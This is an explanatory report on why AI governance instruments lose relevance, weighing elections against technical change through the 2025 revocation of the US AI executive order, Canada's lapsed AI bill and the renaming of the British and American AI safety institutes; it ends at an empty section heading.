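# Political Turnover and Technical Change as Causes of Obsolete AI Governance Instruments

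## AI governance instruments and how they lose relevance

AI governance is the work of steering how people develop and use artificial intelligence. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* includes norms, policies, laws, processes and institutions in the term. A governance instrument is a single rule, body or commitment, such as a statute, a testing institute, a numerical threshold or a treaty. Governments have made many of these since 2023, and several no longer do what their makers intended. Some disappeared after an election. Others remain in force but describe AI systems as they were two or three years ago. Whether elections or technical change more often make instruments obsolete matters to the debate over international AI rules, because sceptics doubt that diplomats can finish such rules before the technology has moved on.

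### Kinds of instrument and who can change them

An executive order is a written directive from the US president. It needs no vote, but it has legal effect only if the president draws on a power from the Constitution or Congress. A later president can generally revoke or modify any earlier order, as Richards explains in *Executive Orders* (2021), written for the Congressional Research Service, which advises US legislators. Congress can also nullify an order that rests on power it delegated, or write the order's content into law. A president needs only a signature to revoke an order. President Donald Trump rescinded 78 of his predecessor's orders and memoranda on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, by his own count in the Federal Register's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

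A statute is a law that a legislature passes, and as a rule only the legislature can amend or repeal it. That takes a majority, often in two chambers, and usually months or years. Legislators tend to leave the detail to agencies. To issue a binding regulation, a US agency must normally publish a proposal, accept public comments and then publish the final text at least 30 days before it takes effect. In guidance, an agency explains how it reads a law or plans to use its discretion, and the text is generally not binding. Agencies can skip the comment period for guidance, so they can issue and revoke it faster, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021).

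Government testing institutes examine AI models for dangerous abilities. Britain and the United States each announced one in the autumn of 2023. Both institutes are part of government departments, so ministers and officials could create them, and can change their tasks, without a new statute.

Voluntary commitments are promises that companies can rewrite whenever they like. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models in 2025. Most such measures were still voluntary in February 2026, although a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of them legally required.

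The least binding instrument between states is the declaration, a joint statement without legal force. Governments seldom amend a declaration; they write another at the next summit or stop mentioning it. A treaty binds the states that ratify it. Amending one usually requires the parties to agree again, and often to ratify again, which can take years. Withdrawing is much quicker, because a single state can typically do so after a period of notice.

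### Five forms of loss, three causes

An instrument loses relevance when it is no longer in force or no longer serves its intended purpose. This can happen in five ways.

| Form | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation | An authority with the power to cancel the instrument does so | Trump cancelled the 2023 US executive order on AI in January 2025 |
| Lapse | Nobody renews, adopts or ratifies the instrument in time | Canada's draft Artificial Intelligence and Data Act died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025 |
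| Redirection | An institution takes on different work, with or without a new name | Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 |
| Postponement | A government moves back the date on which duties begin | The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay parts of the EU's AI Act |
| Overtaking | A definition, threshold or test does not fit later AI systems | Limits on training compute miss improvements that developers make after training |

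Overtaking is the hardest of these to see. A compute threshold is a limit on the number of computing operations used to train a model, and developers who exceed it take on extra duties. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, including letting a model use more computing power while it works out an answer. A threshold's wording can therefore stay the same while the share of capable models it covers falls. Political scientists call this kind of weakening policy drift.

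An AI governance instrument can lose relevance through political turnover, reorientation or technical change. Political turnover is a change of government or leader, usually through an election. Reorientation is a change of policy by a government that stays in office. Technical change is the arrival of AI systems or methods that the drafters did not have in mind. The cause may not be clear from how the instrument ended. A government might revoke a rule because it dislikes the people who wrote it or because the rule no longer makes sense, and the text of the revocation could look the same in both cases. One way to tell the causes apart is to ask whether the instrument would still have lost relevance if the same people had stayed in power, or if AI models had stopped improving.

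Some cases are hard to classify. Ursula von der Leyen headed the European Commission both when it proposed the AI Act in 2021 and when it proposed the delay. This looks like reorientation, but a European election took place between the two proposals.

It can also be unclear how much has been lost when an instrument is revoked. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) points out that Trump's cancellation of the 2023 order left in place what agencies had already done under it. The White House budget office, OMB, then rescinded and replaced its own 2024 memorandum on how agencies should use AI, which is legally a second revocation. But the new memorandum kept the chief AI officers whom at least 57 agencies had appointed by July 2024, along with testing before deployment and written impact assessments for sensitive uses. It also gave agencies until April 2026 to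 meet requirements originally due in December 2024. A count of cancelled documents would therefore record a loss even though most of the safeguards survived.

### Main events, 2023 to 2026

- 30 October 2023: President Joe Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI.
- November 2023: Governments meet at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit and issue the Bletchley Declaration.
- March 2024: OMB issues its first memorandum on agencies' use of AI.
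- May 2024: The second summit takes place in Seoul, where AI companies sign voluntary safety commitments.
- August 2024: The EU's AI Act enters into force, with most duties to begin later.
- September 2024: The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opens a treaty on AI for signature.
- January 2025: Canada's AI bill dies. Trump revokes Biden's order on 20 January, in a list that the Federal Register (2025) printed eight days later, and signs a replacement, Executive Order 14179, on 23 January.
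- February 2025: The third summit takes place in Paris. Britain renames its institute.
- April 2025: OMB replaces the Biden-era memoranda on using and buying AI.
- June 2025: The US Commerce Department renames its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
- November 2025: The European Commission proposes to move back the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which had a starting date of August 2026.
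- February 2026: India hosts the AI Impact Summit, the fourth in the series.

### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Long before these events, scholars of law and technology had reasons to expect that rules would become obsolete because of technical change. The pacing problem is the claim that law and institutions change more slowly than the technology they govern. Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) made the case at book length in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. The argument is that science and technology change at an accelerating rate, while legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to react. As evidence of the acceleration, Gary Marchant, a law professor, cites decades of exponential growth in computing power and similar gains in reading and writing DNA. Regulators end up enforcing rules written for an earlier state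 of the technology, and some new products have no effective overseer.

One of Marchant's examples comes from US air pollution law. Congress tied cleanup requirements to a particular ozone standard and made no allowance for the standard changing, though the same statute told the Environmental Protection Agency to update it periodically. Once the agency did so, enforcing the old requirements unaltered would have been absurd. The law was overtaken, but the example is weaker evidence for the general claim than it first seems. The drafters had ordered the updates themselves, so they could have foreseen the clash and prevented it with better drafting.

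Governments were not especially slow to act on AI in 2023. Eleven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Biden signed his executive order and the Bletchley summit produced a declaration in the same week. Governments also announced plans for two institutes. Legislation took longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and it entered into force in 2024.

David Collingridge described a different difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still control it but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed its design and use, but nobody could have predicted smog or the trouble with leaded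 petrol. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) restates this as a formal dilemma with a prediction horn, where control fails because people know too little, and a control horn, where it fails because the technology has become rigid.

Unlike the pacing problem, Collingridge's dilemma would remain even if legislatures worked as fast as engineers, because they would not know what to forbid. Collingridge argued that technologies become hard to change because they come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds a political explanation, in which people and organisations gather around a technology and want it to continue, so control comes late partly because influential people oppose it.

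Collingridge thought some control was still possible. He advised decision-makers to prefer choices that are easy to correct, where they can find a mistake quickly and undo it at little expense. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers often cite the dilemma but engage little with the rest of his work, including his advice on keeping options open and managing entrenchment. Croy objects that making choices easy to correct costs money, and that nobody can say early on how much to spend on it. In 1908, for example, there was no way to put a price on monitoring air pollution. He concludes that a sensible choice requires at least some ability to predict, which Collingridge had ruled out.

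In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) apply both ideas to AI legislation and warn that detailed mandates risk fixing early assumptions in law. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective measures, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

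### From doubt about treaties to the design of rules

A sceptic can extend the argument to international rules. Whatever delays a national legislature delays a treaty more, because states must agree on a text, ratify it and then repeat much of the process to amend it. If negotiators begin now, they must guess which systems and risks to name, but if they wait, companies and governments will have a great deal invested in the status quo. Either way, the sceptic would expect the text to fit badly by the time it binds anyone. However, the pacing problem did not start out as a case against international rules. The 2011 volume includes a chapter by Abbott (2011), *An International Framework Agreement on Scientific and Technological Innovation and Regulation*.

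The main reply to the sceptic is that politics has removed more AI instruments than technology has since 2023. The events listed above fit that reply well, since the cancelled orders and memoranda, the renamed institutes and the proposed delay in Europe all followed a change of government or of priorities. If this pattern holds, the main danger to an international rule is the next election in a large member state, and the slowness that sceptics count against treaties would help protect them.

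The list is biased in the reply's favour, though, because it counts only dated events. A revocation has a date, but nobody announces when a threshold stops fitting the models it was meant for, so the list will undercount instruments made obsolete by technical change. The reply also doesn't fully answer the sceptic, since a treaty could outlast every government that signed it and still regulate the wrong systems.

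The dispute matters for design because making an instrument easier to update as technology changes can also make it easier for a new government to discard. US rules about agency guidance illustrate the political side, since no new technology was involved. President George W. Bush ordered closer review of important guidance in 2007, and Barack Obama revoked the order. Donald Trump brought back similar requirements in 2019, and Joe Biden revoked them on 20 January 2021. Trump cancelled Biden's revocation, along with other orders, on 20 January 2025. Each president could amend or revoke the policy with only a signature.

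Several remedies on Marchant's list carry the same risk. Expedited rule-making lets an agency write rules faster, but a hostile successor could use a similar shortcut to repeal them. A sunset clause, under which a rule expires unless legislators renew it, removes obsolete law but also lets an unfriendly majority end a useful rule by doing nothing. Broad principles go out of date more slowly than detailed prescriptions, but whoever runs the agency can decide what they mean. Independent institutions probably withstand a change of minister better, though they too depend on outside funding.

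A drafter can give one body the power to update a rule and another the power to abolish it. An adaptation clause does this by letting part of a rule change without re-enacting the whole rule. For example, an agency might revise a compute threshold every year, while only the legislature, or all the parties to a treaty together, could remove the duty that the threshold triggers.

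## Revocation and lapse when a government changes

Executive Order 14110 lasted 448 days, from 30 October 2023 to 20 January 2025. It is the clearest case of an AI governance instrument ending with a change of government, because the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, published both the order and its revocation.

### What Biden ordered

Most of the order instructed federal agencies, but it also led to an important reporting duty for companies. President Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". This meant a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that performs well at dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons or automating cyberattacks. According to the Federal Register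 (2023), companies had to describe their current and planned training runs, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to draw out harmful behaviour. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how much computing power they had.

Officials cannot easily tell in advance which models will be dangerous, so Biden set interim numerical tests. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. For clusters, the threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would reach the 10^26 threshold in about eleven and a half days. In an adaptation clause, Biden told the Commerce Department to replace these numbers with its own technical conditions and update them regularly.

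Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president demand information from companies to assess whether industry can support national defence.

The order also covered the government's own use of AI. Biden gave OMB 150 days to write guidance requiring each agency to appoint a chief AI officer and adopt minimum safeguards for AI uses that affect people's rights or safety. He asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write companion documents to its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. He also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who use their services to train large models.

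### How the revocation worked

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, where it is the 59th of the 78 items listed in the Federal Register. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, in which he refers to Biden's order as already revoked (Federal Register, 2025). The later order is easily mistaken for the source of the revocation because Trump wrote in its opening paragraph that it "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives".

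Trump confirmed the number in a letter to the Speaker of the House on 17 March, published by Congress as the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). He sent it under the laws on national emergencies because Biden's order had amended an earlier one that declared an emergency over foreign cyberattacks. Trump added that this emergency was still in effect, so he had cancelled Biden's instruction to write rules for cloud companies but kept the emergency on which Biden had based it.

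The same distinction applies to most of the order. The revocation ended Biden's directions to officials, but the officials kept the powers that Congress had given them. The Commerce Department could still have demanded reports from AI companies under the Defense Production Act, although the president no longer directed it to.

The revocation left agencies' earlier work in place, so Trump ordered two overlapping reviews. In Executive Order 14148 he told his domestic and economic policy directors to review everything agencies had done under the 78 cancelled documents. In Executive Order 14179 he told his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser to review the AI part of that work for anything that conflicted with a policy of sustaining "America's global AI dominance". Agency heads would then suspend, revise or rescind it, as far as the law allowed.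 If that took time, they had to grant every available exemption in the meantime, so a rule could lose most of its practical effect before anyone formally repealed it. Trump also gave OMB 60 days to revise its two memoranda on AI.

### What happened to the follow-on work

| Work under the 2023 order | Outcome after January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Companies' duty to report large models and clusters | Fell with the order, after one survey in 2024 |
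| Commerce Department rule on quarterly reports | Still a proposal when Biden left office |
| OMB's memoranda on using and buying AI | OMB replaced both on 3 April 2025 |
| Chief AI officers and inventories of AI uses | Survived in the new memoranda |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Outside the revocation, since it predates the order |
| Studies that agencies had already delivered | Complete |

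The Commerce Department sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline. In September it proposed a rule to make the reporting permanent (Federal Register, 2024). Each quarter, companies would have had to report any training run above 10^26 operations planned for the next six months, and then answer detailed questions within 30 days. A company that no longer had anything to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row. The department closed the comment period on 11 October 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election, and did not finish the rule before Biden left. If it had, the new administration would have had to repeal or suspend the rule separately.

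OMB replaced both of its 2024 memoranda on AI ten days after Trump's deadline. (Brookings dates the new ones to 15 April, but the official copies are dated 3 April.) Officials could not have cancelled the one on agencies' use of AI without replacing it, because the AI in Government Act of 2020, passed during Trump's first term, required them to issue guidance of this kind. They acknowledge this in a footnote to the replacement, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The companion memorandum, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), likewise cites a statute on government purchases of AI.

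The new memoranda kept much of the Biden-era system, but the changes affected people outside government. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, a study of whether people can challenge governments' use of AI, that OMB kept appeals and human oversight but no longer required agencies to tell people that AI was involved in a decision or to let them opt out. Brookings notes that the new list of sensitive uses omits some from the Biden-era list, such as AI in election infrastructure and copying a person's likeness without consent. The Trump administration was stricter in other places, requiring agencies to disclose publicly when they exempt a system from the safeguards and barring vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's consent.

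Agencies have continued to publish their AI inventories. They reported about 3,600 uses for 2025, nearly 70% more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Part of the rise reflects changes in reporting, which account for most of NASA's increase from 18 uses to 425. The safeguards for sensitive uses, a category OMB now calls "high-impact", still applied in August 2026. But that month the government's personnel office advised agencies that AI used to support the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Guidance like this can narrow a rule without revoking it.

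A rule that remains formally in force may also never have had much effect. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review that could verify implementation of fewer than 40% of 45 federal AI requirements. Any estimate of what the revocation ended should allow for duties that agencies were not carrying out.

NIST's framework did not depend on the order. Organisations use it voluntarily, and Gaikwad and colleagues found that California and Arkansas had drawn on it in their own AI reports. Trump's revocation of the order ended Biden's request for companion documents, but anyone could still use the framework.

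Studies are harder to classify. Biden had asked agencies to assess the risks of AI in critical infrastructure within 90 days and then at least once a year. An assessment delivered by January 2025 could still be used, but Trump had cancelled the instruction to write the next one. Because AI changes so quickly, the yearly updates were probably more valuable than the first assessment.

### Had technology overtaken the order by January 2025?

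The numerical threshold was the part of the order most vulnerable to technical change. In September 2024, Commerce Department officials wrote that 10^26 operations "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use". They estimated that zero to 15 companies would exceed the reporting thresholds for models or clusters.

According to Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computing power developers use, the first known model above the threshold was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, a few weeks after the revocation. Epoch AI can only count models it knows about and can estimate, so an unannounced model might have crossed earlier. The estimates are also rough. Epoch AI's figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released that May, is 1.5 × 10^26, but it labels this figure speculative and thinks the true number is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so the model could be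 on either side of the threshold.

Trump therefore revoked the reporting duty just as it was about to matter. Because the duty covered planned training as well as finished models, xAI may well have been subject to it before Grok-3 came out. Extrapolating from trends at the time, Epoch AI expected around 30 models above the threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

There were also early signs that highly capable models could stay below the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the leading models of early 2025, with about a third of the threshold amount. But Biden had given officials the power to adjust the numbers, and their proposed rule raised the networking speed in the definition of a large cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second.

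Trump gave no technical reason for the revocation. In Executive Order 14148 he justified all 78 cancellations together, with complaints about diversity programmes, immigration, climate policy and inflation, and did not discuss AI. Three days later he described existing AI policies as barriers to innovation and called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas", but he did not argue that models had changed since 2023 or that the threshold was set at the wrong level. The closest thing to a technical argument came in April, when Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed slow AI adoption on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" in a White House (2025) announcement. But he was talking about how agencies buy technology, and the purchasing memorandum OMB had just replaced was only about six months old.

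The order meets the previous section's test for political turnover. If AI had stopped improving in 2023, Trump would almost certainly still have revoked it, since the Republican platform had promised to do so in July 2024. If Biden's party had kept the presidency, the order would probably have stayed in force, perhaps with a different threshold. The adaptation clause was a reasonable defence against new technology, but it could not stop a new president from revoking the order, because the duty and the power to update were in the same revocable document.

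### Canada's AI bill and the US chip rule

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed in January 2025 without being voted down. The government had introduced it in June 2022 as part of a larger bill on privacy. It would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems and left much of the detail to later regulations. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in late 2023 the responsible minister proposed amendments to cover general-purpose AI. The bill was still in committee on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and that the governor general had prorogued Parliament. Prorogation ends a session, and government bills that have not become law lapse with it.

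Mark Carney replaced Trudeau as Liberal leader and won the election that April, but his government did not revive the Act that year. Political turnover was the immediate cause of the lapse, but technical change may have contributed by delaying the bill. The minister's amendments gave the committee more to examine, and the longer a bill spends in Parliament, the more likely it is that a resignation or election will end it before it passes.

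The American rule on worldwide chip exports got further. The Commerce Department published it in January 2025, in the last week of Biden's term. Under the rule, about 18 close partners could buy advanced AI chips with few limits, most other countries faced caps, and countries under US arms embargoes, including China, remained largely cut off. It also restricted exports of the weights (the learned parameters) of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same number as in Biden's order. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it.

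On 13 May, two days before that deadline, the department's new leadership announced that it would rescind the rule and told enforcement staff not to apply it. Officials argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with countries in the second group. As with Biden's order, they objected to the policy itself and did not argue that new chips or models had made it obsolete.

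A published regulation is usually harder to undo than an executive order, but this export-control rule had two weaknesses. Congress exempts such rules from the normal requirement to invite public comments, which makes them quicker to issue and to drop. The 120 days that companies had to prepare also ran well into the next president's term. If the rule had already applied for a year, companies and foreign governments would have organised around it, and some of them might have defended it.

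### Does legal form decide how long a protection lasts?

Gaikwad and colleagues conclude from cases like these that the form of an instrument determines how long a protection lasts. Most of their paper is about North Carolina, where they interviewed nine members of the state's AI council, but they base this claim on public records from the United States, Canada and the European Union. They distinguish protection through inventories, which let a government see which AI systems it runs, from protection through recourse, which lets an affected person find out that AI was involved in a decision, challenge it and have it corrected.

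In the United States, the first Trump administration ordered agencies to list their uses of AI in December 2020, and the inventories have lasted through two changes of president. A 2024 memorandum added duties to notify people and let them opt out, and a 2025 memorandum removed them. In Canada, recourse rests on a directive that the executive can amend, and a proposed statute lapsed. The EU's recourse duties are in legislation and have survived, although lawmakers have deferred the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027. Gaikwad and colleagues conclude that recourse created by administrators comes faster than recourse in a statute but is easier to revoke.

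These are only a few cases, and the American ones do not fit the theory neatly. The inventories and the notice duty both began as executive instructions, yet only the inventories lasted. One explanation, which supports the theory, is that Congress later wrote the inventories into the Advancing American AI Act, so a president could no longer abolish them alone. Biden cited the act when he told OMB to collect them.

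Trump's officials kept the post of chief AI officer, although it rested on Biden's order and OMB's guidance and they were free to drop it. They gave its holders the job of promoting faster adoption. A statute can also be short-lived if the lawmakers who passed it change their minds. Colorado adopted a broad AI Act in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with a law that still provides for notice, correction and human review but leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

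Legal form seems to determine how hard a protection is to remove. Revoking Biden's order took one signature and removing the notice duty took a new memorandum, whereas abolishing the inventories would take an act of Congress. Whether a new government makes the effort depends on how much it dislikes the protection, and Trump's officials had their own reasons to want a list of the government's AI systems and someone in each agency to promote them.

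## Renaming and redirecting AI safety institutes

Trump's officials redirected the chief AI officers but kept their title. Since February 2025, governments have renamed three bodies that test advanced AI models or help others test them. Britain renamed its institute, the United States renamed its own twice, and the two countries and eight other members renamed the international network they belong to. All three bodies still existed in December 2026, so a count of cancelled instruments would omit them.

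| | British institute | American centre | International network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | AI Safety Institute (2023), AI Security Institute (February 2025) | AI Safety Institute (2023), Center for AI Standards and Innovation (June 2025), Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (autumn 2026) | International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (December 2025) |
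| Remit | Lost bias and free speech, gained criminal misuse | Kept testing and voluntary standards, gained a duty to resist foreign regulation | Shifted from AI safety in general to the science of evaluation |
| Budget | About $80–90 million a year by 2026, then an extra £120 million | $10 million a year in 2024 and in 2026, plus a loan | Relies on members |
| Staff | More than three times the American number | Small, with several departures | Relies on members |
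| Access to models | Voluntary, and since September 2026 subject to US requests for a first look | Voluntary agreements with five large developers | Through members |
| Publications | Continue | Model assessments mostly stopped in June 2026; guidance resumed by December | First guide to best practice in 2026 |
| Leadership | Interim director from September 2025, then Henry de Zoete | Two directors left in 2026; the head of the parent agency is acting director | United States as first chair, then Britain as coordinator |

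### Britain's AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit in November 2023, building on a taskforce that had started work that April. The institute planned to examine whether advanced models could help people cause serious harm, how the models might affect society (for example through biased output), how secure they were, and whether people could lose control of them.

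Keir Starmer's Labour Party won the election of July 2024 and kept the AI Safety Institute's name for seven months. On 14 February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that it would become the AI Security Institute. It would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech, and would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. Kyle nevertheless said that the institute's work would not change. This was probably true for most of the staff, because tests for dangerous abilities had been central from the start.

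*AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, describes the change as broadening the institute's original work on safety testing to include cyber threats, offensive AI abilities and hostile uses. It leaves out the topics that the government dropped and dates the renaming to January 2025, a month too early.

Politics explains the change better than technology does. Models still produced biased output in 2025, and the government did not claim otherwise. Kyle made the announcement three days after the Paris summit, where the new US vice president, JD Vance, had warned against heavy regulation and told delegates he had not come to talk about AI safety. Labour had already governed for seven months, so this was a sitting government changing direction, though the US election may have encouraged it.

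The institute has gained money and influence since then. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) reports that the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and that the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency. Adam Beaumont came from the intelligence agency GCHQ in September 2025 to serve as interim director. The Labour government then replaced him with Henry de Zoete, a former AI adviser to Sunak, the Conservative prime minister who founded the institute.

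*Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, in The Straits Times, reports that on 24 October 2026 the government of Andy Burnham promised the institute an additional £120 million, along with £100 million for a new laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. Burnham is the third prime minister to hold office since the institute was founded. Ministers argued that Britain would get the economic benefits of AI only if its infrastructure and public services could withstand cyber, biological and other AI-enabled attacks. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in security incidents during testing in the preceding months. Adopting the word "security" in 2025 probably helped the institute get the new funding, because its name and remit made it an obvious place to spend the money.

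### American limits on British access

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until US authorities had reviewed them. Politico broke the story and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior US official told Politico that the administration wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and said this was the policy for every new frontier model.

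Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, saying that only a set of US organisations could use it. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month the company had declined to submit a model. De Zoete acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee but said his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

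The White House's stated request was only for a delay, but testers are most useful in the weeks before a launch, when the developer can still fix what they find. If the US review takes up those weeks, the British institute may get the model at the same time as the public. The institute cannot demand earlier access because it has no regulatory powers and companies take part voluntarily.

British officials played down the effect and said the two governments were working closely together. But the institute had lost access to at least one leading model, even though its remit, budget and government had not changed. Its relevance depends partly on US government decisions, because most of the companies whose models it most needs to test are American.

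### The American centre under three names

The US AI Safety Institute began within the standards agency NIST in November 2023, shortly after Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Its goals were to assess risks, publish safety benchmarks and form a consortium of outside organisations, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. By September 2024 it had drafted guidelines for preventing the misuse of powerful models. The software industry group SIIA (2024) sent comments on them to Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's executive director. The staff also tested unreleased models with British colleagues, according to NIST's list of the institute's work.

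Kelly left soon after Trump took office. In early 2025 the institute narrowly escaped deep cuts by the administration's cost-cutting team, and US officials left it out of the Paris summit. According to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*, the administration planned that new name in May and drafted an announcement that kept the institute's responsibilities largely the same. On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name without the word "safety".

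Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the centre's primary role as more or less the same as before, while Investing News Network saw a sharp departure. The centre's list of tasks gives some support to both readings. It would still write voluntary guidelines, sign testing agreements with companies and evaluate dangerous abilities. It would also look for backdoors, meaning hidden ways for an attacker to control a system, in models from rival countries.

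One openly political addition was that the centre must represent American interests abroad "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The phrase still appears on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, which uses the body's third name. The rest of the remit on that page closely matches the 2025 list, with "SI" replacing "AI".

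Testing continued under the second name. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). Developers often supplied versions with weakened or missing safeguards, which let testers measure what a model could do if someone got past its refusals. New agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also allowed tests in classified settings. The centre had renegotiated its Biden-era partnerships to fit Lutnick's directions and Trump's AI plan.

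The serious disruption came in the spring and summer of 2026, about a year after the first renaming. In April the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead the centre, but the White House removed him after four days. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. In May the Commerce Department took its announcement of the three new testing agreements off its website. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that the White House had ordered this while it finished an executive order on AI.

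*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, the Hindustan Times' reprint of the Journal's story, reports that about a week after Trump signed that order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing model assessments while agencies implemented the order. Staff kept evaluating models internally. Some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more control over testing, and others resented it because they thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

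The halt was only partial. On 17 July NIST released its findings on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which the centre judged probably the most capable open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) at the time of its release. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates its overall abilities as equal to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. An assessment of a Chinese competitor fits the administration's interest in the AI race. In 2024, by contrast, the institute published joint pre-release findings on American models.

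Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. In November the centre still had no permanent leader, and NIST's head was filling in, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Two former officials told the news agency that the White House had recently asked the centre to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared political staff could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money. Because the arrangement is informal, outsiders have no document to check it against.

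By early December the centre was publishing guidance again. NIST lists a set of practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation, and a draft on measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives someone attempting a harmful task. Comments on the draft are open until 22 February 2027. Guidance of this kind describes how others can test models, but does not include the government's findings from testing a particular model.

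The budget has barely changed during this period. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the institute in 2024, and the centre's annual allocation was still $10 million in 2026. The Associated Press says that is about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer adds half of a two-year loan to reach about $15 million for 2026, and estimates that the British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80–90 million a year, so Burnham's extra £120 million equals nearly two years of that budget.

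In June 2026, a House committee tried to make the centre's position more secure by advancing a bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would raise the centre's funding to $20 million, the most that House rules allowed, and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. An earlier draft from two of the representatives involved would have authorised $100 million. The bill as it stood would not oblige the White House or AI companies to act on the centre's findings.

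### "Super intelligence" in federal documents

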